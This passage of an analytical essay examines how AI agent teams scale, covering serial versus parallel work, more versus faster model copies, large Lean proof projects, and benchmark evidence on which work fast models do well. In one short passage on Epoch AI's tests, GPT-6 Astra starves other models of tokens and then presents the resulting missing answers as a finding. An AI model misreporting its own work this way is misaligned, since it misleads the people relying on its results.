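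Agent use is very uneven and has grown quickly. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June the heaviest 1% of the company's daily users regularly ran many agents at once, for a combined total of more than 60 hours a day. In the research department, median use, measured in output tokens, was 56 times as high as in November 2025. Growth at that pace can't last long, but it means figures from August may already be out of date.

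There is less data from other companies. Epoch AI cites reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which it converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. That is four days of thought at the human thinking rate, or between 0.125 and 1.25 days of work at GPT-5's rate on software tasks. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, or between 0.6 and 6 days of work. These figures cover only token use and spending limits, not what the companies got in return.

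OpenAI tried to measure results by having an AI system classify the tasks its researchers gave to agents, estimate how long each would take a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. The judgements cover only tasks with a clear outcome, and OpenAI describes its methods as preliminary.

The agents still needed a lot of supervision. Researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output, because people still decided what to work on and which results to pursue. Each additional agent on long tasks therefore takes some of a researcher's time, and OpenAI has far fewer researchers than chips.

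## How much of the work can be divided among copies?

A hundred copies of a model running at human speed together produce about 830 tokens per second, the same as one copy running at 100 times human speed. Which arrangement finishes a task sooner depends on how much of the task is parallel work, which different copies can do at the same time, and how much is serial work, which must be done one step after another.

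Suppose an organisation wants to check 10,000 files of code for a security flaw, and each file takes 3,000 tokens of thought, or six minutes at the human thinking rate. The whole job takes 1,000 hours at that rate. A hundred copies running at human speed check 100 files each and finish in 10 hours. A single copy running at 100 times human speed checks a file every 3.6 seconds and also finishes in 10 hours.

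Now suppose the organisation wants a proof made up of 100 lemmas (intermediate results). Each takes an hour at the human rate, and nobody can tell what the next lemma should be until the previous one is proved. Only one of the hundred human-speed copies can work at a time, so the proof takes 100 hours. The fast copy spends 36 seconds on each lemma and finishes in an hour.

The other 99 copies can help if attempts often fail. If each attempt at a lemma takes an hour and succeeds one time in ten, one copy at human speed needs 1,000 hours on average to finish the proof. When all 100 copies attempt the same lemma at once, at least one nearly always succeeds, so the proof takes about 100 hours. The fast copy, retrying after each failure, needs about 10 hours.

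Most projects are somewhere between these two tasks, and two limits apply to all of them:

finishing time ≥ the larger of (all tokens ÷ combined output speed) and (tokens in the longest chain of dependent steps ÷ output speed of one copy)

Extra copies can share a project's total work, but only faster copies can shorten the time taken by its longest chain of dependent steps. Dividing the project's total tokens by the tokens in that chain gives a rough estimate of how many copies it can use, which is 10,000 for the files and 1 for the proof.

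### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives a precise form to the distinction between work that can be done in parallel and work that must be done in sequence. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to machine learning. They claim that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and predicting how physical systems change, requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation.

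A problem counts as parallel if the number of successive steps it needs grows very slowly with its size when the work is divided among a large but limited number of processors. Adding a million numbers qualifies, because processors can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, reaching the total in 20 rounds. Two million numbers need only one more round. Formally, the number of steps can grow no faster than a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, and the number of processors no faster than a power of the size itself.

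The class of parallel problems is called TC. It is part of a larger class, P, which contains the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a power of their size. Any problem in P but outside TC is inherently serial. Liu and colleagues assume that such problems exist, which is widely believed but not proven.

Liu and colleagues give Rule 110 as an example of work that is hard to divide. It is a system in which a row of cells, each on or off, produces the next row. Eight fixed rules determine the state of each new cell from three cells in the row above. A computer can calculate all the cells of a row at once, but no known method gets to row 1,000 without working through most of the rows before it. Colliding billiard balls are another example, because someone could in principle arrange them to carry out any computation. The paper also compares easy Sudoku puzzles,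 where a solver can fill in many blanks independently, with hard ones, where each blank depends on others.

A language model's forward pass has a fixed number of layers, however long the input, so a single pass can solve only parallel problems. A model gets past this limit by writing out its reasoning, since each new token can build on all the tokens before it. If a problem is inherently serial, a hundred copies that each write 1,000 tokens cannot in general replace one copy that writes 100,000.

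Liu and colleagues prove that the limit also applies to diffusion models, which produce their whole output at once and then refine it over many rounds. If the refining network has a fixed depth, the model can still solve only parallel problems, even with unlimited rounds.

A manager cannot work out from these results how many agents to put on a project. The results concern the hardest cases of a problem, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most cases that come up in practice, or give a good enough approximate answer. Checking 500 invoices, for example, is not one of these hardest cases. The theory also describes how the number of steps grows as problems get larger, so it is of little use for a single report or legal case. For answering mathematical questions, the task closest to research, inherent seriality is hypothesised, not proven.

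People can also remove dependencies by agreeing on things in advance. Once two programmers agree on how their halves of a program will connect, both can start work, even though neither half runs without the other.

### Diminishing returns to more researchers

Economists usually model total output rather than individual steps. In a common model, the rate of research progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power λ between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, 100 times as many researchers make progress 10 times as fast, and doubling their number increases the rate by 41%. Progress grows more slowly than the number of researchers because they spend time coordinating, duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results.

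Extra speed may avoid much of this penalty. If everyone in a team of 100 thinks and communicates 100 times as fast, the team does a hundred years of thinking in a year, without any new members to brief or to duplicate the work of others. In the model, speed multiplies progress directly:

rate of progress ∝ speed × (number of copies)^λ

If λ is 0.5, then 10,000 copies running at human speed make 100 units of progress. A hundred copies running at 100 times human speed produce the same number of tokens but make 1,000 units of progress. This advantage shrinks if the research has to wait for experiments, because running the models faster does not shorten the experiments.

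This formula has no upper limit, so enough extra researchers can produce any rate of progress. In an essay on parallelisation and the technological singularity, Epoch AI considers a model with a ceiling on how well research inputs can work in parallel. In that model, whether AI research would speed up without limit depends partly on how quickly better technology raises the ceiling.

Estimates of the returns to more AI researchers differ a lot. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that AI systems improving AI research could outweigh diminishing returns. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is much more sceptical, arguing that extra agents often solve a problem sooner but help much less with problems too hard for one agent. Part of the evidence comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold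 while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Fitting a power law to those figures gives an exponent of about 0.1, which is probably too low for λ because the supply of chips also limits the number of experiments, and one good experiment can be worth many poor ones.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Some of the most detailed records of large agent teams come from mathematics. In 1995 Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Mathematicians wanted to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and expected this to take years. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete Lean proof that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. It has 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

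Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The team then switched to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of statements to be proved, with Fermat's Last Theorem at the top. Any agent can split a statement into smaller ones and post them to the graph, and any other agent can find unproved statements that are ready to work on. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind Prove2Me, describes this single tree of statements, linked by Lean proofs, as the platform's key idea.

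Prove2Me stores each statement separately from its proof, so an agent can build on a theorem that another agent is still trying to prove. Agents could therefore work on much of a long chain of reasoning in parallel. Wiles's argument starts from the Langlands–Tunnell theorem and later switches from the prime number 3 to 5. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents had proved the switch by the second day but were still working on Langlands–Tunnell on the fifth.

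The agents could work out of order because most of the important statements were already known from the proof by Wiles and others. A mathematician looking for a new proof does not have that advantage, so their work is closer to the example of the 100 lemmas.

Humans contributed little. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, occasionally set priorities with messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". People wrote no mathematics apart from a one-line statement of the theorem. The agents wrote the intermediate statements themselves and usually checked one another's before trying to prove them, which caught several false ones early. They were worse at estimating how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of one major theorem would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening.

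The agents wrote about 6 billion tokens, or about 100 working years of thought at the human rate. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* gives the cost as $300,000 at list prices, compared with a five-year grant of £1 million for a mathematician to do the same job. The true cost was probably higher, because the $300,000 covers only the tokens the agents wrote. Coding agents usually read far more than they write, so reading could easily have cost more than writing, even with the standard discounts for text a model has recently processed.

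Anthropic later repeated the proof with a much larger team and an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. One lead agent and 999 helpers finished in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). The lead divided up the work, and the agents claimed tasks and exchanged notes through an ordinary shared database. Each agent had its own virtual machine. In earlier tests where the agents shared one machine, more than half the runs with 100 agents had to be stopped or restarted because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

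The second team was about 9 times as fast as the first and used a third as many tokens. But it had a newer model and started with 47 lemmas that the first team had proved, as well as a list of 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the extra agents helped.

The token count suggests that the agents spent much of their time not writing. A third of 6 billion tokens, spread over 1,000 agents and 28.7 hours, is about 19 tokens per second for each agent. Artificial Analysis measured the released model at 103 tokens per second. If the early version ran at a similar speed, the average agent was writing for about a fifth of the time and spent the rest reading, or waiting for Lean or for something to do.

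### The classification of finite simple groups

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean version of an even longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups, which is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and the project produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. That is 1.8 million lines a day, compared with 1.2 million for Anthropic's first Fermat run.

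People seem to have played a larger part here. Axiom gave the agents an initial blueprint of the proof, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors, eight of them for mathematical work.

The published proof was also an imperfect plan. Most of its mistakes were minor, such as typographical errors and missing assumptions, but Axiom called 34 differences from the published record noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which the project had to find another route. A project planned as parallel work can therefore acquire new serial work partway through, when a gap turns up and nobody yet knows how to fill it.

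### Why automatic checking helps

In both projects, Lean could check each finished piece, so nobody had to trust or even read the work of the agent that wrote it. A failed attempt used up tokens and computer time but could not damage the pieces built on top of it. In most other work, somebody has to check what each agent has done, and the GDPval calculation showed that checking can take far longer than the work itself.

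Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement as written, but not that the statement means what its author intended, so Claude's agents reviewed one another's statements. For the final theorem, Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, argues that Lean code gives an important signal but that AI-written code needs further tests. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers, none with Lean code, because of a sign error.

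OpenAI has also used a very large team of agents to find a new proof. On 1 September 2026 it set an unreleased model to work on unsolved Millennium Prize problems. A week later it announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that roughly 10,000 agents took part and that the work cost "millions of dollars", or at least a few hundred dollars per agent. Large teams can therefore do more than fill in the details of a known proof. But the model was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and one success doesn't show whether 100 agents would also have found the proof.

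### Experiments on teams of agents

Controlled experiments have had more mixed results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. Every configuration had the same prompts, tools and computing budget, so each team had to divide its budget among its members. This comes close to testing whether one copy or several get better results from the same number of tokens.

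Teams with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where different agents can examine different parts of a question. On web browsing, the best arrangement was a team of equals, which scored only 9.2% higher than a single agent. On a planning game in which each move affects the next, every kind of team scored lower than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Each team member had fewer tokens, and the team spent some of them passing along information that a single agent would already have had.

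Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less left to gain and coordination took as much work as before. Kim and colleagues found that errors multiplied 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked the results before combining them. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, so the 45% threshold is only a rough guide, but the model correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of the configurations they held back to test it.

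Lin (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, found even less benefit. Lin used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, to run six multi-agent systems and a single agent on ten benchmarks. One multi-agent system scored about the same as the single agent. The other five scored 2.56 to 11.29 percentage points lower and had a worse trade-off between accuracy and cost.

Results are better when agents have plenty of computing power and can tell whether they are making progress. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) describes teams of agents that had no assigned roles and shared their findings through a common folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team solved as many tasks as a group four times as large whose agents worked separately, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. However, a team of 33 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved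 just 8% of the tasks.

Another of their tests was to compress a program that recognises handwritten digits. Four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol working together got it down to 1,957 bytes with 99.4% accuracy. The best human solution took 2,461 bytes, and the best of four separate attempts took 3,160. An agent that finds a trick for saving bytes can show the others, who can immediately check that it works. Park and colleagues warn that independent agents may do better when computing is limited or progress is hard to measure. Limited computing may partly explain why Kim and colleagues, who fixed the total budget, found so many cases where teams did worse.

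How agents divide their work can matter as much as how many there are. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had agents build a web browser from scratch over nearly a week, and they wrote more than a million lines of code. Cursor says that planners split up the work, workers did their tasks without coordinating with one another, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue.

In a later test, Cursor had an old and a new version of its system rebuild the database program SQLite from its documentation, with the same models and the same amount of time. With the model Grok 4.5, the new version passed 80% of the hidden tests after four hours, while Cursor had to stop the old one early. The old version did worse despite making far more changes to the code. The Decoder reports that it saved 68,000 changes in two hours, about 70 times as many as the new one, and ran into more than 70,000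 conflicts between those changes.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives a possible reason why hierarchies help. Current agents work well with other agents they can treat like tools, sending a clear request and getting back a result. They have more trouble when nobody is in charge and the other agents are long-lasting peers with their own goals.

### More copies or faster copies?

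The examples so far have assumed that running a copy faster doesn't reduce the total work the chips can do. In practice, chips that run one copy at 100 times human speed could run many more than 100 copies at human speed, or 1,000 under Steinhardt's k² rule. The table shows how long those chips would need for the 10,000 files and the 100-lemma proof, if every attempt succeeds.

| Arrangement of the same chips | Files | Proof | Both tasks |
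|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies at human speed | 1 hour | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| 11 copies at 20 times human speed | 4.5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 1 copy at 100 times human speed | 10 hours | 1 hour | 11 hours |
| 1 copy at 57 times human speed and 570 at human speed | 1.75 hours | 1.75 hours | 1.75 hours |

For an organisation with both tasks, the best arrangement is to have one fast copy work on the proof, using 43% of the chips, while hundreds of slow copies check the files. The k² rule underestimates how many chips speed requires, so on real hardware the fast copy would be slower or use more of the chips, but a mixture would still make sense.

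The economists' formula can also show when fewer, faster copies would make more progress. If an organisation makes its copies s times as fast but can then run only 1/c as many, progress is multiplied by s ÷ c^λ. Progress increases if λ is less than log s ÷ log c.

Companies that buy tokens can work out c from the price. At the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), each token costs twice as much in Fast mode. Fast mode also writes up to 2.5 times as fast, so an hour of continuous writing costs up to 5 times as much as an hour from an ordinary copy.

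| Basis for the trade-off | Gain in speed | Reduction in copies | Faster copies win if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's k² rule | 25-fold | 125-fold | 0.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 Fast mode, by price | 2.5-fold | 5-fold | 0.57 |
| Dean's hypothetical 2027 chips | 30-fold | 440-fold | 0.56 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast, by price | 8-fold | 48-fold | 0.54 |
| SemiAnalysis benchmark | 10-fold | 300-fold | 0.40 |

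Faster copies are better in every case except the last if λ is 0.5, but more copies are always better if it is 0.7. These thresholds assume that the copies spend all their time generating tokens. When they spend much of it waiting for programs to run, generating tokens faster helps less, so the thresholds are lower.

For the file check, λ is almost 1, so an organisation should run as many slow copies as it can. The same applies to other large sets of separate jobs, such as answering customers' questions, and to searches where many attempts can run in parallel and a computer can recognise a success. Faster copies are worth paying for when each result determines the next step, or when a task is too small or its parts too interdependent to divide. An engineer trying to find out why a service has just failed would probably rather have one fast agent than fifty slow ones, because each test depends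 on the result of the last.

The best choice between running more copies and running copies faster can change during a project. In Anthropic's first Fermat run, the agents could work on many separate theorems for most of the 11 days, but the last steps combined the main branches of the argument. Once there are fewer open tasks than copies, an organisation with general-purpose chips can switch some chips from running idle copies to speeding up the few that still have work.

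## Which kinds of work can fast models do well?

Running more or faster copies of a model only helps with work the model can do, and Steinhardt's "sped-up worker" would have different strengths and weaknesses from a person. Evolution had a very long time to make people good at seeing, walking and handling objects, but almost none to make them good at algebra. A language model gets its abilities mostly from text on the internet. Steinhardt argued that by the time a model can follow a video as well as a person, it will probably be far better than people at mathematics, programming and hacking.

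A model's success at one task is a poor guide to whether it can do another. In October 2026 the best models could prove difficult new theorems but were still unreliable at designing clear charts. We could safely assume that a human colleague who proved such a theorem could also design a clear chart.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls this unevenness "jagged". Mollick thinks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, but finds it well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Because the gaps are no longer simple errors or made-up facts, they are harder to describe, and presumably harder for a busy user to notice.

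Steinhardt expected fast models to have the most effect on work that meets three conditions:

- The model is strong at it compared with people.
- Any data it needs from outside arrive quickly and cheaply, which excludes slow physical experiments.
- It splits in advance into parts that the model can do reliably, or it has an automatic measure of success that can steer the model.

Mathematics research meets all three. Steinhardt predicted that the 2030 model would outcompete most professional mathematicians wherever a computer can check the results. In machine learning, the model would run experiments and write them up, while people chose the direction and evaluated the results. Steinhardt expected physical work to come later, because data about it are expensive to collect and people are naturally good at it.

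### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

Steinhardt gave even odds that the 2030 model would pass a specific test. The model and the mathematics faculty of the University of California, San Diego would try to prove the same five theorems, picked at random from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*. To pass, the model would have to prove more of them than the median professor and take less than the median time on those it proved.

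By late 2026 models had gone well beyond that standard. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes the best models. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, gives the same score.

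FrontierMath problems have definite answers, so a program can grade them, but somebody has to know each answer in advance. Unsolved problems are a better test of research ability. AI systems solved several famous ones in the autumn of 2026, including the Navier–Stokes problem in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November.

Three of the results come from theoretical computer science. The first concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. Researchers had found faster methods but conjectured, in the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that the number of steps must always grow exponentially with n. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), where o(n) means a quantity that grows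 more slowly than n, gives a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm with no human input. Many proofs that other problems are hard relied on the hypothesis, so they no longer show that those problems are hard.

The second result concerns the permanent of a square grid of numbers, which is a sum of products that each take one number from every row and column. The determinant is the same sum with some of the signs reversed, which allows a shortcut for computing it quickly. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on 23 November that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because over ordinary numbers the additions and multiplications needed grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. This statement, known as VP ≠ VNP, had been an open problem since the late 1970s.

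The third is a proof, which OpenAI released a day later, that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The fastest possible method for multiplying two very large n-by-n grids of numbers therefore takes about n^2.25 operations. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. They had also relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for years. A model that only repeated the opinions in its training text would have got both wrong.

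OpenAI released versions of all three results for Lean, the proof checker used in the Fermat and finite-groups projects. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) adds that researchers posted simpler refutations of the hypothesis within days, so people can also follow the argument.

People still have to check that the formal statement is the right one. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, describes this check for an AI-written proof about Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics. Physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version while the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased. The "mass gap" half of the Yang–Mills problem was still open in late November.

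Speed is already useful in quantum computing research. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day.

Outsiders can't tell from these successes how often models fail, because companies announce the problems their models solve but not how many others they tried. The Hodge conjecture and P versus NP were still open in late November, though any AI company would have liked to settle them. People had also posed nearly all of the solved problems years earlier, so the proofs are little evidence that models can choose worthwhile questions. The 2030 model would need that ability to automate almost all mathematics research, as Steinhardt claims it could, although his narrower prediction about "well-posed theorems" has come true early.

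### The elliptic-curve seeds

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects much of the internet's traffic. Several widely used American standard curves each come from a seed, a 160-bit number that a fixed procedure turns into a curve. The procedure prevents a designer from directly choosing a weak curve. But a designer who knew of a secret weakness could have tried one seed after another until the procedure produced a curve that had it. The US National Security Agency supplied the seeds for a standard adopted in 2000. It did not explain them, and some people suspected a backdoor.

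Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the source of the ECDSA curve seeds in under half an hour. Human searchers had followed an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase, but they actually came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Such a generator leaves much less freedom to pick a convenient seed, so a backdoor is now much less plausible.

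The answer is easy to check because anyone can start the same generator at the same clock time and compare its output with the published seed. A wrong explanation would match a given seed by chance about once in 10⁴⁸ tries. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result and described it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

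This puzzle meets Steinhardt's conditions almost perfectly. The model needed no new data from the outside world, and a program could reject each wrong guess immediately. But this is only one case, and most work in cryptography fits the conditions less well. For example, a designer who proposes a new cipher has no quick test to show that nobody will ever break it.

### Software and security

Steinhardt expected superhuman programming by 2030. Models are now very good programmers, but the evidence is more mixed than in mathematics. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index, with separate versions for mathematics and software. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. So even the leading models differ in what they do best.

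On Terminal Bench 4.0, a test of long, messy command-line jobs, MindStudio reports scores of 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 37.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. SemiAnalysis's *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) is an even harder test. It covers eleven fields in which SemiAnalysis expects AI to be most valuable, including software engineering, chip design and law, and the best model scored 12%. An update at the end of November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but described it as bad at software engineering.

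Latent Space, which had early access to GPT-6 Astra, came to almost the opposite view. After using more than 20 billion tokens on practical tasks, its writers described the model as a fully capable AI engineer. The two verdicts concern slightly different models, but both can be roughly right, because builders of frontier benchmarks look for tasks that current models fail, while early users try a new model on the work they already have. An organisation whose programming is mostly routine should probably give more weight to Latent Space's experience, although early users' impressions are weak evidence.

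In OpenAI's records of its own researchers, people had to step in during most of the longer tasks that agents succeeded at.

Programmers check code mainly by running tests, which takes seconds or minutes. Tests are a weaker check than Lean because they cover only the situations that somebody thought of, so a program can pass every test and still fail in use.

Steinhardt expected models to be superhuman at hacking, partly because they can search a large body of code more thoroughly than a person can. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on the security benchmark ExploitBench. *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* (Linford, 2026) reports that an AI system belonging to the company Calif found a critical 12-year-old flaw in Java.

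Confirming that a flaw exists is usually easy, but confirming that a repair is safe is harder because the repair must remove the flaw without breaking anything that depends on the old code. Linford reports that bank executives and the NSA privately told Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had caused recent outages. A faster model would find more flaws, but it could easily make that problem worse.

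This ability is not confined to the leading companies. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Anyone can download such a model and run it as fast as their own chips allow.

### Proteins and robots

Steinhardt thought the 2030 model might also be superhuman at protein engineering if its developer trained it on the right kind of data. OpenAI has reported an early result: a laboratory made and tested 322 proteins whose shapes GPT-6.2 had designed, and 35 attached to their intended targets (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*).

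That is a success rate of about 11%. If each design independently had that chance of binding, a laboratory that tested 30 would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one that binds. A low success rate is acceptable when a test gives a clear answer and failures do no harm. In practice, some targets are much harder than others, and a protein that attaches to its target is still far from being a medicine. The result is promising, but it doesn't establish that the model is better than human experts or specialised software.

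On robotics, Steinhardt gave a 40% chance that by 2030 a general-purpose model would be able to assemble a scale replica of a Ferrari by itself. Artificial Analysis's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a much easier test, in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A simulation can pause while a model thinks, but a real robot that is about to drop something has to react in time, so output speed may matter more for real robots than for most office work.

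Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports a higher success rate on a narrower job. In a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid running DeepMind's robotics models picked and packed car parts with 96% success. If each part independently has a 96% chance of success, the robot would handle 20 parts without a mistake only 44% of the time. Both results fit Steinhardt's expectation that physical skills would develop more slowly than digital ones. Even so, a general-purpose language model that can control a humanoid at all is a considerable advance on 2023.

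### Research and other open-ended work

Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its own staff's work. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried to hand over several regular tasks to the best agents, and they failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a larger test in October, in which six models were given 11 tasks such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. People graded the results against the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the best score, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

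A score of 65% is a failure on this scale, because a manager would have sent the work back. It doesn't mean the models did 65% of the work either, since they may have met the easier criteria. The models were good at suggesting promising research directions but worse at turning them into experiments somebody could carry out.

In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to measure the abilities of other models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A human researcher could make the same mistake, but an experienced one would probably wonder why so many answers were missing. In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart crammed with information, while Epoch AI's designer had made a simple one.

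Newer models improved on some of this. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a check by another copy would not have helped much.

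The finding that no model passed any task slightly understates what models can do. Epoch AI had already removed one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first try. Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two whole research projects, on questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Steinhardt predicted a similar division of labour for machine learning in 2030, with models carrying out experiments and people judging the quality of the results. Two projects are too few to give a failure rate, and agents keep getting better. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also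 warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

### Office and freelance work

Models can already do many ordinary writing tasks passably. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study described by MIT Sloan, collected more than 60,000 evaluations from workers who judged AI output on text-based tasks from their own occupations. The models did a minimally sufficient job on roughly 50% to 75% of the tasks with no editing. Fortune (2026) adds that their success rate never exceeded 50% for "superior" work. The success rate was lower for skilled legal and computing jobs than for the text-based parts of construction and maintenance. The study came out before the strongest models of late 2026, so its figures are probably now too low.

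For work that spans a whole day with changing responsibilities, choosing the right model matters far more than running it faster. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports on 18 models that worked through simulated nine-hour days, in which their responsibilities changed and they had to follow an organisation's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the models completed fewer than 20%.

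Some failures are hard to see because everything in the answer is correct. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, gives an example in its tax-work benchmark, *DAYJOB* (2026). Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wanted to know whether to complete its sale in October 2026 or January 2027. To avoid tax on up to $250,000 of the gain, a seller must usually have lived in the property for two of the previous five years. The agent correctly concluded that either date would qualify. It did not mention that Anna would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, a deadline she could miss if the sale fell through or took longer than planned.

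A good tax adviser would have mentioned the deadline without being asked. A checker who only compared the answer with the question would have approved the agent's work, and a client could easily have done the same.

Freelance projects with visual or audio output are harder still. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which clients had paid freelancers an average of $600 to do. One freelancer spent 60 hours building a 3D model of a set of earbuds and animating five of its features. The best agents completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard at the index's launch, and HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* gives a top score of 4.17% for mid-2026. The Center for AI Safety's newest figure is 15.8%, which is a rapid improvement, but an organisation using the best agent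 would still have to redo or repair about five in six projects.

Sehwag, a researcher, told HCAMag that agents fail more because they are unreliable than because they generally lack skill. They can do parts of a project but seldom complete all of it correctly. For example, an agent might design an attractive window with the wrong dimensions, which no client would pay for.

### Why checking matters more than difficulty

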